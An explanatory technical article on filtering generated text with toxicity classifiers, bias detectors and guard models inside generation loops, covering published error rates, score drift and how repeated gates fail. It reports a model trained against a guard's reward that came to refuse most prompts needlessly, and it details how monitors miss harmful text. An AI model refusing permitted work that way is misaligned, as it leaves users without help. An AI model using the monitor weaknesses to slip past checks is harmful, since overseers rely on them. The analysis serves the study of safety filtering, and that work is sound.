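# Filtering generated text with bias detectors and toxicity classifiers at every iteration: effectiveness and known failure modes

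## How a classifier becomes a gate inside a generation loop

Many systems that generate text with a language model check each output with a classifier before releasing it. The classifier is a second model that estimates how likely the text is to be toxic or biased, and it becomes a gate when its score decides whether the text passes. If the score is too high, the system discards the text and tries again, or asks for a rewrite, and then checks the new version. A generation loop is a process that repeats steps like these, each building on what the last one kept.

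*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) includes a complete example. A language model was given the opening of a sentence about people who publicly refuse meat out of concern for animals, and it continued that they "are some of the most hypocritical people I've ever met". Perspective API, a free Google service that scores comments, rated the continuation 0.521 for toxicity and 0.568 for insult, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program turned the higher score into a line of feedback ("57% toxicity of insult") and prompted the model for a different continuation. In the second version, the same people "turn around after their day job and eat meat when nobody is looking". This version scored 0.066, below the limit of 0.10, so the loop stopped.

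The rewrite removes the insult but keeps the charge of hypocrisy. If anything, the charge is firmer, because the rewrite presents as fact what the first draft gave as a speaker's opinion, that these people secretly eat meat.

### Toxicity and bias

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. A toxicity score therefore predicts how readers will react, not whether the text is true or fair to the people it describes. The service also gives separate scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few other attributes. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

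Social bias is different from toxicity, and polite text can contain it. Ur Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to continue a sentence in which a new lead surgeon enters the operating room and the nurses look to someone. The model wrote "him for guidance". That wording would not make anyone leave a discussion, but a second copy of the model, prompted to rate fairness from 0 to 1, gave it 0.30. It gave 1.00 to versions with "her" or "them".

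Distributional bias is a skew that shows up only across many outputs, such as nearly every surgeon being male. A gate that checks one text at a time cannot detect this skew, because a single text that calls a surgeon "him" is not clearly wrong when plenty of surgeons are men. The gate can only flag each "him", and if it did so every time, the output would contain only female surgeons.

### Four kinds of checker

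The simplest checker is a word list, which returns yes or no for each word. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues prevented the language model GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanity and slurs by setting the probability of those words to zero. A list ignores context and cannot catch an insult made of ordinary words. It would have passed the draft about hypocrites, which contains no swearwords.

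A classifier is trained on comments that people have rated, and it gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The version of Perspective that Gehman and colleagues used was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. Its developers calibrated the scores to match observed frequencies, so a score of 0.5 can be read as a 50 percent chance that the text is toxic. A text that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily more severe.

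Such classifiers often score text with very little context. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of automatic labelling of online comments, ran several of them, including the open-source Detoxify, whose original model was trained on Wikipedia talk pages. Each classifier was given a comment without the one it was answering. Without that context, a reply that quotes an insult to object to it looks much like the insult.

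A guard model is a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen Team at Alibaba describes in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), reads the policy and the dialogue so far. It returns a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm, and for a model's response it also reports whether the response was a refusal. The operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode). Stereotypes, discrimination, hate speech and insults all share one category, "Unethical Acts", so the output does not show whether the guard flagged the text for rudeness or for bias. The verdicts also depend on the mix of training examples. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model began to pass borderline texts that it had previously called unsafe.

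A judge model is a general language model prompted to score text. Ur Raheem's judge took in a sentence and a candidate word and returned one score for fairness and one for fluency. It could also output an explanation of the problem, for example that the word reinforces a stereotype about who becomes a surgeon. A judge is the easiest checker to build because a new definition of fairness needs only a new prompt, but that definition may never have been checked against human ratings. Ur Raheem collected none, and notes that the scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard of fairness.

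### Where the gate sits

The most fine-grained gates check every token (a word or fragment of a word) as the generator emits it. The guard in *PGuard* (2026) scores the text so far using the internal state that the generator already computes to predict the next token. Each category of harm has its own threshold, the score at which the gate stops a text instead of passing it. The operator chooses whether a flag only produces a report, interrupts the response or steers it elsewhere. There is also a two-tier arrangement, in which a check that takes little compute runs on everything and only flagged content goes to a slower guard that reasons about it.

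The meaning of a sentence is seldom settled halfway through. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that token-level checks therefore give unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, and it checks completed sentences instead. The Qwen Team, which also built a token-level guard, had to define when a single token is unsafe. The team cut a harmful response off at each token in turn and had several models complete each fragment. It marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85 percent of the completions were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also classified the fragment itself as unsafe.

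Other systems check a segment at a time. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds the newest 40 tokens in a buffer, hidden from the reader, and a guard model checks the response again after every 20 new tokens. If the guard detects harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens, rewinds the generator to the point before them and generates that stretch again, up to five times. The reader notices only a pause. The system cannot retract text that has already left the buffer, so when the guard detects harm late, part of the harmful text stays on the screen.

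Checking the full draft, as Gou and colleagues did, gives the classifier the most context but makes the reader wait longest. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), an entry in a text-detoxification contest, also checks the full draft and rewrites it again if a classifier puts the probability of toxicity above 0.5. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) uses a judge model instead of a classifier. The judge checks each response for harmful content and violations of ethical principles, and writes feedback for up to three revisions.

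The gate can also filter generated text before it enters a training set. Gehman and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on web documents from the non-toxic part of their corpus. Developers can do the same with synthetic text by generating a large batch, dropping what fails, and training on the rest. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how developers now build similar data filters, though not specifically for toxicity. A person defines the category, an AI agent tunes a labelling prompt, a strong model labels examples with it, and a compact classifier learns to imitate the labels. A wrong decision at this stage harms no individual user, but it changes what the next model learns.

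In a variant of this, the score becomes the training signal. The Qwen Team gave a small model a reward of 1 when the guard classified its output as safe and 0 otherwise. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, refusals rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. Most of these refusals were unnecessary. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the model refused only 5.3 percent of the time, and an independent guard still rated 98.1 percent of its responses safe.

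### What happens after a failure

When a text fails the check, the system can reject it and sample another from the same prompt. It can also revise the text, either without feedback or by critique-and-revise, where the generator receives the reasons the text failed. If the text was meant for a training set, the system can drop it. Another option is best-of-N, which generates N candidates and keeps the one the classifier scores best. It needs no threshold and always returns a text, even when all N candidates are bad.

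The general loop looks like this:

```
draft = generate(prompt)
for attempt in 0 .. max_retries:
    score = classifier(draft)
    if score < threshold:
        return draft                   # the gate passes it
    if attempt < max_retries:
        draft = generate(prompt)       # reject and resample
        # or: draft = revise(draft, feedback)
return fallback                        # last draft, best draft,

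# refusal, or human review
```

Gou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.10 and allowed four corrections. Some texts never pass, so it matters which version the last line of the pseudocode returns. One of their failures began with a joke about the Darwin Awards, a mock prize for people who die stupidly. The draft scored 0.339. The first rewrite repeated it and scored the same, the second scored 0.255 but was ungrammatical ("a fellow in Belgium was down it"), and the third scored 0.629. Their published algorithm returns the final round's output without scoring it again. Ur Raheem's keeps the best-scoring version so far, so its output can't score worse than the first draft with the same judge.

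When a person does the revising, text that keeps failing the classifier tends to go to another person. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents a setting for news-site comment sections that warns commenters when their text scores above 0.8 on Perspective's scale. The commenter can edit the text, and if the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator, who can publish it anyway.

Unlike resampling, revision has the added problem of preserving the draft's meaning. In *N-Critics*, Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop on a complaint about automated phone lines. Their critics had marked the complaint as 57 percent profanity, and the rewrite scored 0.035. But the rewrite ended by describing a service "designed to make us feel valued", which reverses the complaint unless it is read as sarcasm.

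An obvious remedy is to add a second threshold. In *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) require each rewrite to score low on toxicity and high on similarity to the original, with up to three rounds to satisfy both. But in one of their examples, a Chinese sentence calling disabled people a burden to society was rewritten to call them a part of society. A similarity score can easily miss this reversal because the two sentences share most of their words. The reversal may be a good outcome for a chatbot, which has no opinion worth preserving here, but a tool that edits other people's comments would be misrepresenting what they said.

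### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 texts reach a gate and 50 of them are harmful. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Gate stops | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of texts reaching the gate that are harmful, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the gate lets through, 10 of 50, or 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the gate stops, 95 of 950, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of stopped texts that are harmful, 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.

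This gate reduces the share of harmful texts among those released from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. But seven of every ten texts it flags are harmless, and a revising loop rewrites those too.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same classifier screens 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, it stops 400 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 89 percent. Researchers often add extra toxic text to their test sets, as Gehman and colleagues did deliberately because toxicity is fairly rare online. A published precision measured on such a set will be much higher than the classifier's precision on ordinary traffic.

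A stricter threshold misses less harmful text but blocks more harmless text. The Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity and Bias Detection*, an overview of the technique, adds that the people affected often disagree about the acceptable balance. Thresholds vary accordingly. Using Perspective's score alone, Gou and colleagues set the threshold at 0.10, Gehman and colleagues at 0.5, and Coral at 0.8. The draft about hypocrites, which scored 0.521, fails the first two but would pass Coral's and appear under a news article without a warning.

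### What the evidence has to answer

A falling score is weak evidence that harm has fallen when the same classifier both guides the loop and evaluates the result, as Perspective did for Gou and colleagues. For this reason, the Qwen Team did not use its own guard model to measure safety.

Filtering may also make the text less meaningful, varied or fluent, or cause the model to answer fewer prompts. A toxicity score doesn't measure any of these losses.

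People disagree about what counts as harm, but a gate has to either pass or block each text. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that raters disagreed in some way about 85 percent of the comments they saw.

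## Measured error rates of toxicity classifiers and bias detectors

### Guard models on general harms

Filters differ widely in their error rates, which determine how much harmful text they release and how much harmless text they block. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on the same material, built from 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57 percent of them unsafe. The safe prompts came from real chatbot conversations. The unsafe ones came from a safety benchmark that covers nine kinds of harm, including hate speech, and some of them disguise their intent. Four language models answered the prompts. Two had ordinary safety training, and two were altered copies that no longer refuse, which provided many harmful answers. The resulting benchmark holds 5,000 sets of a prompt, the model's reasoning and its final response, and 45 percent of the final responses are unsafe.

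The final responses most closely match the drafts that a generation loop checks. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, had the best balance of errors on these responses, flagging 14.8 percent of the safe ones and missing 10.6 percent of the unsafe ones. Prompts were easier to judge. PolyGuard-8B, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the institute Ai2, flagged 9.1 percent of the safe prompts and missed 9.6 percent of the unsafe ones.

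Many of the other guards had much higher rates of one type of error than the other. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 had false positive rates far above their false negative rates, so they would block a lot of harmless text. Llama Guard 1, the larger Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard had the opposite problem. Upgrading from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4 would therefore be enough to take an operator from blocking too much harmless text to letting through too much harmful text.

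Even the balanced guards would raise many false alarms on ordinary traffic. On the benchmark, 83 percent of the responses that YuFeng-XGuard-8B flagged were unsafe. If its error rates stayed the same but only 5 percent of responses were unsafe, it would flag about 45 unsafe responses and 140 safe ones in every 1,000, a precision of 24 percent.

Wu and colleagues rank the guards by F1, a common summary score for classifiers. It combines precision with recall, which is the share of harmful texts that the checker catches (100 percent minus the false negative rate):

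F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a checker that misses most harmful text gets a low F1 however precise it is. Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100.

F1 does not count the harmless texts that a checker correctly passes, so it depends on the proportion of texts that are harmful. A checker that catches 80 percent of harmful texts and flags 10 percent of harmless ones has an F1 of 84 when half of all texts are harmful, but 43 when 5 percent are.

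As a baseline, a checker that flagged every final response in TRACE would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 45 percent and an F1 of 62. The two ShieldGemma models had lower F1 scores, at 50 and 58. Llama Guard 1 scored 35 because it missed most of the unsafe responses.

Most of the labels behind these figures were set by a majority vote of three large language models. People reviewed a text only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its vote. An "error" is therefore usually a disagreement with the three models. One of them was a Qwen model, and the five guards with the highest F1 on final responses were all built on Qwen models. Their lead may partly reflect a tendency for Qwen models to label texts the same way.

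Whether a guard over-blocks or misses harmful text can depend on the test set. In *POLY-GUARD* (a benchmark, not the PolyGuard model), Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 texts. Language models had written the texts to break or follow rules from over 150 policy documents. The smaller ShieldGemma, which over-blocked in TRACE, caught 2.6 percent of the harmful texts about messaging platforms and none of those about finance or law. WildGuard, which missed too much harmful text in TRACE, caught 85 to 88 percent of the harmful social media texts, more than any other guard.

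ShieldGemma covers only sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, which could explain the zeros for finance and law. That limited coverage doesn't explain why the model missed nearly everything on messaging platforms. The two teams may have given ShieldGemma different instructions or cut-offs. Their safe texts also differed. Kang and colleagues rewrote unsafe texts to keep the topic but make the intent harmless, while the safe prompts in TRACE were ordinary chatbot requests. An operator can't assume that a published error rate will hold for a loop that produces a different kind of text.

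Critique-and-revise loops also need the checker to identify what is wrong. Only three of the guard families in TRACE explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues compared the words of each explanation with the passages the panel had quoted as evidence. On final responses, the best guard scored 13.7 out of 100 for overlap. This measure is harsh, because a sound explanation can paraphrase the offending passage. But some explanations were plainly mistaken, such as when GPTSafeGuard flagged a harmless exchange about investment products as unqualified financial advice. A generator given this feedback would try to fix a problem the draft did not have.

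### Social bias is harder to detect than hate

Guard models do much worse on social bias, especially when the wording is polite. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets, and about 70 percent of the texts were biased. Each checker had to name which of nine characteristics (such as gender, race, religion or disability) a text targeted, if any. The table gives the results for four of the checkers, counting a text as flagged if the checker named at least one target. The last column applies the measured error rates to text of which 5 percent is biased.

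| Checker | Unbiased texts flagged | Biased texts missed | F1 | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), no examples | 18.4% | 44.0% | 69 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), no examples | 68.6% | 10.8% | 84 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B), ten examples | 55.7% | 4.6% | 89 | 8% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 22.5% | 4.7% | 94 | 18% |

Llama 3.1 is a general language model that the team prompted with a policy, as a developer would prompt a judge model. The 8B version has an F1 of 84, but a checker that flagged everything would score about 82 when 70 percent of the texts are biased. All the general models in the study flagged more than half of the unbiased texts, and the worst flagged 78 percent. When the team added labelled examples to the prompt, the two Llama models missed less bias but raised more false alarms.

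DeBERTa is a smaller, older kind of language model that reads text but does not write it. After fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, it had the best F1 and took about 0.1 seconds per text, compared with 0.6 for the 70B model. But it flagged more than a fifth of the unbiased texts. If 5 percent of texts were biased, more than four in five of its flags would be false.

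Llama Guard 3's F1 scores varied sharply with the type of bias, which the overall figures don't show. With ten examples in its prompt, it scored 90 on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful posts, and 84 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Its ToxiGen score was the highest of any checker with separately reported results. On stereotypes, it scored only 36 (StereoSet) and 17 (BBQ). On the datasets that link occupations to genders, it scored 0 on BEC-Pro and Winogender and less than 1 on both parts of WinoBias. The fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 100 on BEC-Pro, 90 on Winogender, and 92 and 99 on the two parts of WinoBias.

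Guard models probably score near zero because developers build them to catch content such as insults, and a sentence that makes the surgeon a man contains none. But a developer who uses Llama Guard 3 to screen output for bias will get a "safe" verdict on almost every sentence of this kind, and will learn almost nothing from it about whether the output stereotypes anyone.

### Why familiar data flatters a classifier

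The fine-tuned classifiers score high partly because the test texts resembled their training data. Majumdar and colleagues trained them on about half of the pooled texts and tested them on the rest, after removing test sentences that were nearly identical to training sentences. The remaining test sentences still came from the same twelve datasets, with the same style and labelling rules. BEC-Pro consists of sentences built from a few templates, so a classifier that has learned the templates can score 100 without recognising the same bias in free-flowing text.

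CrowS-Pairs, ImplicitHate and SBIC also made the task too easy because they contributed only biased texts to the benchmark. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on each, so DeBERTa's scores of 97, 99 and nearly 100 are weak evidence that it can distinguish biased from unbiased text. A classifier could even learn to flag anything written in the style of those datasets. DeBERTa scored lower on three of the datasets that contain both kinds of text: 77 on StereoSet, 83 on ToxiGen and 85 on RedditBias.

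Fan, Chen and Liu (2025), in *BiasGuard*, evaluated a classifier on five datasets, including ToxiGen, on which it had been trained. Its accuracy was 90 percent on ToxiGen but between 41 and 60 percent on the other four, where it was wrong about half the time. A developer who saw only the ToxiGen result would greatly underestimate the classifier's error rate on the other datasets.

Toxicity classifiers have the same problem. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 83 of which tested it as a classifier. When these tests used toxicity labels, the labels usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Good agreement then shows that the classifier learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity. Perspective can perform poorly on tests that differ more from its training data.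 The review cites a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human codes for incivility was no higher than 33 at any threshold the researchers chose. Perspective doesn't quite measure incivility, but researchers often use its score as though it did.

### Over-fairness errors and written rules

Text that mentions a stereotype in order to reject it is a frequent source of false alarms. In one sentence from the RedditBias dataset, the writer complains that "they think every black person is a criminal". The dataset labels it unbiased because the writer is objecting to the stereotype. A classifier that relies on surface patterns may flag it because it mentions a racial group next to an accusation of crime. Fan and colleagues call this kind of error over-fairness, meaning that an overcautious checker treats harmless text as biased. In a revising loop, such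 an error would make the generator rewrite a defence of a group as if it were an attack.

BiasGuard, their bias detector, is a language model that reasons from written rules before it gives a verdict. It works through these steps:

1. It identifies the group in the sentence and the behaviour or trait that the sentence attaches to it.
2. It compares the sentence with definitions of each type of bias.
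3. It decides what kind of statement the sentence is, for example a direct claim, a report of someone else's view, a rhetorical question, sarcasm or a denial.
4. It applies seven standards, such as whether the sentence generalises to a whole group or offers evidence.
5. It answers yes or no, with a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The third step does the most to prevent over-fairness, because denying a stereotype counts as unbiased under the rules. Under the seventh standard, offensive words in a quarrel between individuals do not count as bias against a group.

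Fan and colleagues trained BiasGuard in two stages. First, a larger model applied the rules to labelled sentences and wrote out its reasoning, and the smaller BiasGuard learned to produce similar reasoning. Then BiasGuard generated eight chains of reasoning for each sentence, using a setting that made them vary. The team paired chains that reached correct verdicts with chains that reached incorrect ones, and trained BiasGuard to make the former more probable relative to the latter.

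The next table compares BiasGuard with GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that the team used as a judge with and without the rules. The first number in each cell is accuracy and the second is the over-fairness score, both in percent. The paper defines over-fairness as the ratio of wrong positive predictions. It appears to divide their number by the total number of texts, so the score is not a false positive rate.

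| Dataset | GPT-4o, no rules | GPT-4o with rules | BiasGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxiGen | 66.8 / 10.3 | 68.4 / 8.5 | 73.2 / 8.0 |
| Implicit Toxicity | 54.3 / 5.0 | 75.0 / 5.6 | 81.0 / 1.3 |
| SBIC | 58.0 / 40.4 | 80.8 / 5.6 | 74.0 / 13.2 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 62.1 / 16.1 | 70.9 / 16.5 | 71.3 / 12.5 |
| RedditBias | 53.9 / 16.7 | 75.0 / 10.0 | 79.3 / 8.9 |

On SBIC, a collection of mostly social media posts, nearly all of GPT-4o's errors without the rules were false alarms. Adding the rules to the prompt cut these false alarms, called over-fairness, from 40.4 to 5.6 percent. BiasGuard's special training added less than the rules did. BiasGuard scored four to six points higher than the prompted GPT-4o on three datasets, barely higher on the Gab Hate Corpus, and lower on SBIC. Two of the datasets where it scored higher, ToxiGen and RedditBias, also supplied its training data. A developer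 with a judge model in the loop could therefore get much of the benefit by writing the criteria into the prompt.

Even so, BiasGuard gave the wrong verdict on 19 to 29 percent of the texts. Some of the rules are also contestable, such as those that count strongly subjective words like "bad" and "better", or opinions without supporting evidence, as signs of bias. Applying these rules strictly to every draft would probably discourage some ordinary expressions of opinion.

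### Detecting change between two versions

A revising loop has to judge whether the new version is better than the old one, which is harder than judging a single text. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) measured how well Llama Guard 3 makes this comparison. They wanted to know whether quantization, which compresses a language model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, made responses more or less biased, so they had Llama Guard 3 classify each response from before and after.

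One graduate student then checked the guard by hand, labelling 400 responses (200 before-and-after pairs) without seeing its verdicts. The guard had marked half of the pairs as changed and half as unchanged. The student agreed with 88 percent of the "unchanged" verdicts but only 64 percent of the "changed" ones.

The accuracy of a "changed" verdict depended on the task. These verdicts were right 85 to 90 percent of the time when the models were replying in a conversation, 55 percent when they were justifying a biased claim, and 40 to 50 percent when they were continuing a biased passage. Each figure is based on only 20 verdicts and could easily be off by 20 points. Hua and colleagues warn that on the tasks with less accurate verdicts, the true rate of change may be half the guard's measured rate.

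When a guard compares two texts, misjudging either one can lead it to report a change that did not happen. This problem affected Qwen3Guard, which was also tested against the student's labels, more than Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdicts on single responses were right 93 percent of the time, but on pairs its "changed" verdicts were right 78 percent of the time and its "no change" verdicts 72 percent. The comparison between the two guards is rough because the team had selected the pairs by Llama Guard's verdicts.

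A revising loop stops when a draft's label changes from "unsafe" to "safe". The hand check pooled changes in both directions, and those changes came from compression instead of rewriting, so its percentages will not apply exactly to such a loop. But any loop that counts successes this way should have the same weakness, reporting some drafts as repaired that were harmless from the start and others that are still harmful after the rewrite.

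### Perspective API and scores that change over time

Error rates can also change after a developer has measured them. Perspective API runs on Google's servers, and Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, has repeatedly retrained the model. Users could not stay on an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce all of them.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published with Perspective's scores in 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, a drop of 46 percent (the paper gives 49). The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

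A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped about 10,000 of these prompts in 2020 and passed them in 2023. An operator who saw the rejection rate fall could easily conclude that the generator had improved. The newer scores may well be more accurate, since Jigsaw retrains the model partly to correct biases and other weaknesses. Rescoring alone can't show whether they are, because it compares two versions of the classifier with each other and not with human ratings.

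The updates also changed published comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, had ranked 37 language models by how often their output scored as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs about six months after HELM's release, the toxicity rates of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

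Changes in classifier scores over time are especially a problem for detoxification research, because researchers often compare new methods with scores from older papers. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent. This measure is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6 percent. A competing method scored in 2023 could therefore have appeared almost ten points better than UDDIA's published figure without being any better.

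According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text (about 80 words of English), a limit that its published documentation did not mention. A gate that submitted a full draft in one piece would have missed an insult after that point. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.9 can mean a 90 percent chance of toxicity only where half of all texts are toxic. If only 5 percent are toxic, and the score is otherwise accurate, the chance is about 32 percent.

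In the research that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 papers used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. When the same classifier does both, the evaluation can't reveal the filter's errors. If the classifier wrongly scores some kind of harmless sentence as toxic, as Perspective did with some African American English, the filter removes those sentences, the model trained on the rest seldom produces them, and the model gets a better toxicity score as a result. Insults that the classifier fails to recognise stay in the training data, and they go undetected again when the model repeats them.

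Using a different classifier for evaluation helps only if it makes different mistakes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. A loop that filtered text with Perspective and evaluated it with Detoxify would therefore not have an independent evaluation.

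After 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective API or recheck an old score. Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing it, and the closure notice offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which can be used for historical comparison, but researchers won't be able to rerun experiments such as the one by Gou and colleagues with the original classifier. Operators who still use Perspective to accept or reject text will need a new classifier and threshold, because a score of 0.5 from another classifier doesn't mean the same thing.

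Some of the replacements could drift in the same way. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, and the company may change the model without changing the name developers use to call it. An open-weight guard model stays fixed once downloaded, but its definition of harm depends partly on the prompt, and few people keep track of prompt versions. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts at regular intervals and recording the date each time. They propose this for benchmarks, but it would also work for a gate. If the scores change, the checker has changed, and earlier results need rescoring before they are compared with new ones.

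## What probability theory predicts when a gate is applied repeatedly

Published error rates apply to a single check, but a generation loop may run many checks before it releases any text. The combined error rate depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. The worked examples below use invented error rates.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a gate stops 5 percent of harmless texts, and every text has to pass ten checks. If the checks err independently, a harmless text passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so about 40 percent of harmless texts fail at least once. If the same classifier scores the same text ten times and always returns the same score, only 5 percent fail.

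Real loops fall between these two figures, partly because some checkers vary from run to run. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a comparison of hate-speech detectors on German newspaper comments, found that a classifier built on BERT, a small language model, gave the same verdict when it checked the same text again, while most of the other systems could give a different one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models judged the same pairs of responses repeatedly and changed their preference about 14 percent of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on one benchmark gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

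A loop also changes the text between checks, and a guard's score may change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase responses and scored every version with six guard models. The chance that any paraphrase would flip the label was below 1 percent when a guard had rated the original confidently safe, but between 24 and 83 percent, depending on the guard, when the original score was ambiguous.

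False alarms fall mostly on borderline texts, so the share of harmless texts stopped grows more slowly with repeated checks. Suppose one harmless text in ten is borderline, and each check stops 41 percent of the borderline texts and 1 percent of the others. The average false positive rate per check is 5 percent. After ten independent checks, the loop has stopped nearly all the borderline texts but only about 10 percent of the others, or about 19 percent of all harmless texts.

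This arithmetic applies when a text has to pass every check. CARE, which rechecks a response after every 20 new tokens, would run about ten checks on a 200-token response. Each check covers much of the same text, so the total should stay well below 40 percent.

When a loop retries until a draft passes, each retry gives harmful text another chance to pass the gate. If a gate misses 20 percent of harmful texts and all five drafts for a prompt are harmful, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If 2 percent of prompts always lead to harmful drafts and the rest never do, the loop releases harmful text for 0.4 percent of prompts with one attempt each, 1.3 percent with up to five, and the full 2 percent with unlimited attempts, as if there were no gate. A loop that refuses or asks for human review after one or two failures avoids most of this increase.

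### Why precision falls with each gate

The standard formula for precision, as given in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, shows how it depends on the base rate:

precision = base rate × recall / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

A gate lowers the base rate of harmful text at later stages. Suppose 100,000 texts, 2 percent of them harmful, are filtered by three gates in sequence. Each gate misses 20 percent of the harmful texts that reach it and stops 5 percent of the harmless ones, independently of the other gates.

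| Gate | Harmful texts arriving | Harmless texts arriving | Harmful stopped | Harmless stopped | Precision | Harmful share of what passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 2,000 | 98,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 24.6% | 0.43% |
| Second | 400 | 93,100 | 320 | 4,655 | 6.4% | 0.09% |
| Third | 80 | 88,445 | 64 | 4,422 | 1.4% | 0.02% |

The first gate cuts the share of harmful texts from 2 percent to 0.43 percent (400 in 93,500), but only a quarter of the texts it stops are harmful. The second gate has the same error rates and still removes most of the remaining harmful texts, but its precision is 6.4 percent (320 in 4,975) because so few harmful texts are left. The first gate stops about 3 harmless texts for each harmful one, the second about 15, and the third about 69.

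*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that overlooking the base rate in this way is an old error, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0 percent at a 2 percent base rate, so about 24 of every 25 flags were false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that when attacks become ten times rarer, a detector's false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep its precision the same. Precision also declines in toxicity filtering. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that after strong filtering, human raters considered most of the remaining high-scoring texts non-toxic.

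The table is too optimistic about how much harm the later gates catch, because real classifiers tend to fail on the same texts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, r, into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

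effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, applied the formula to 21 judge configurations and also found about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, so a gate from another developer helps more than a second prompt for the same model, but the remaining correlation limits the gain.

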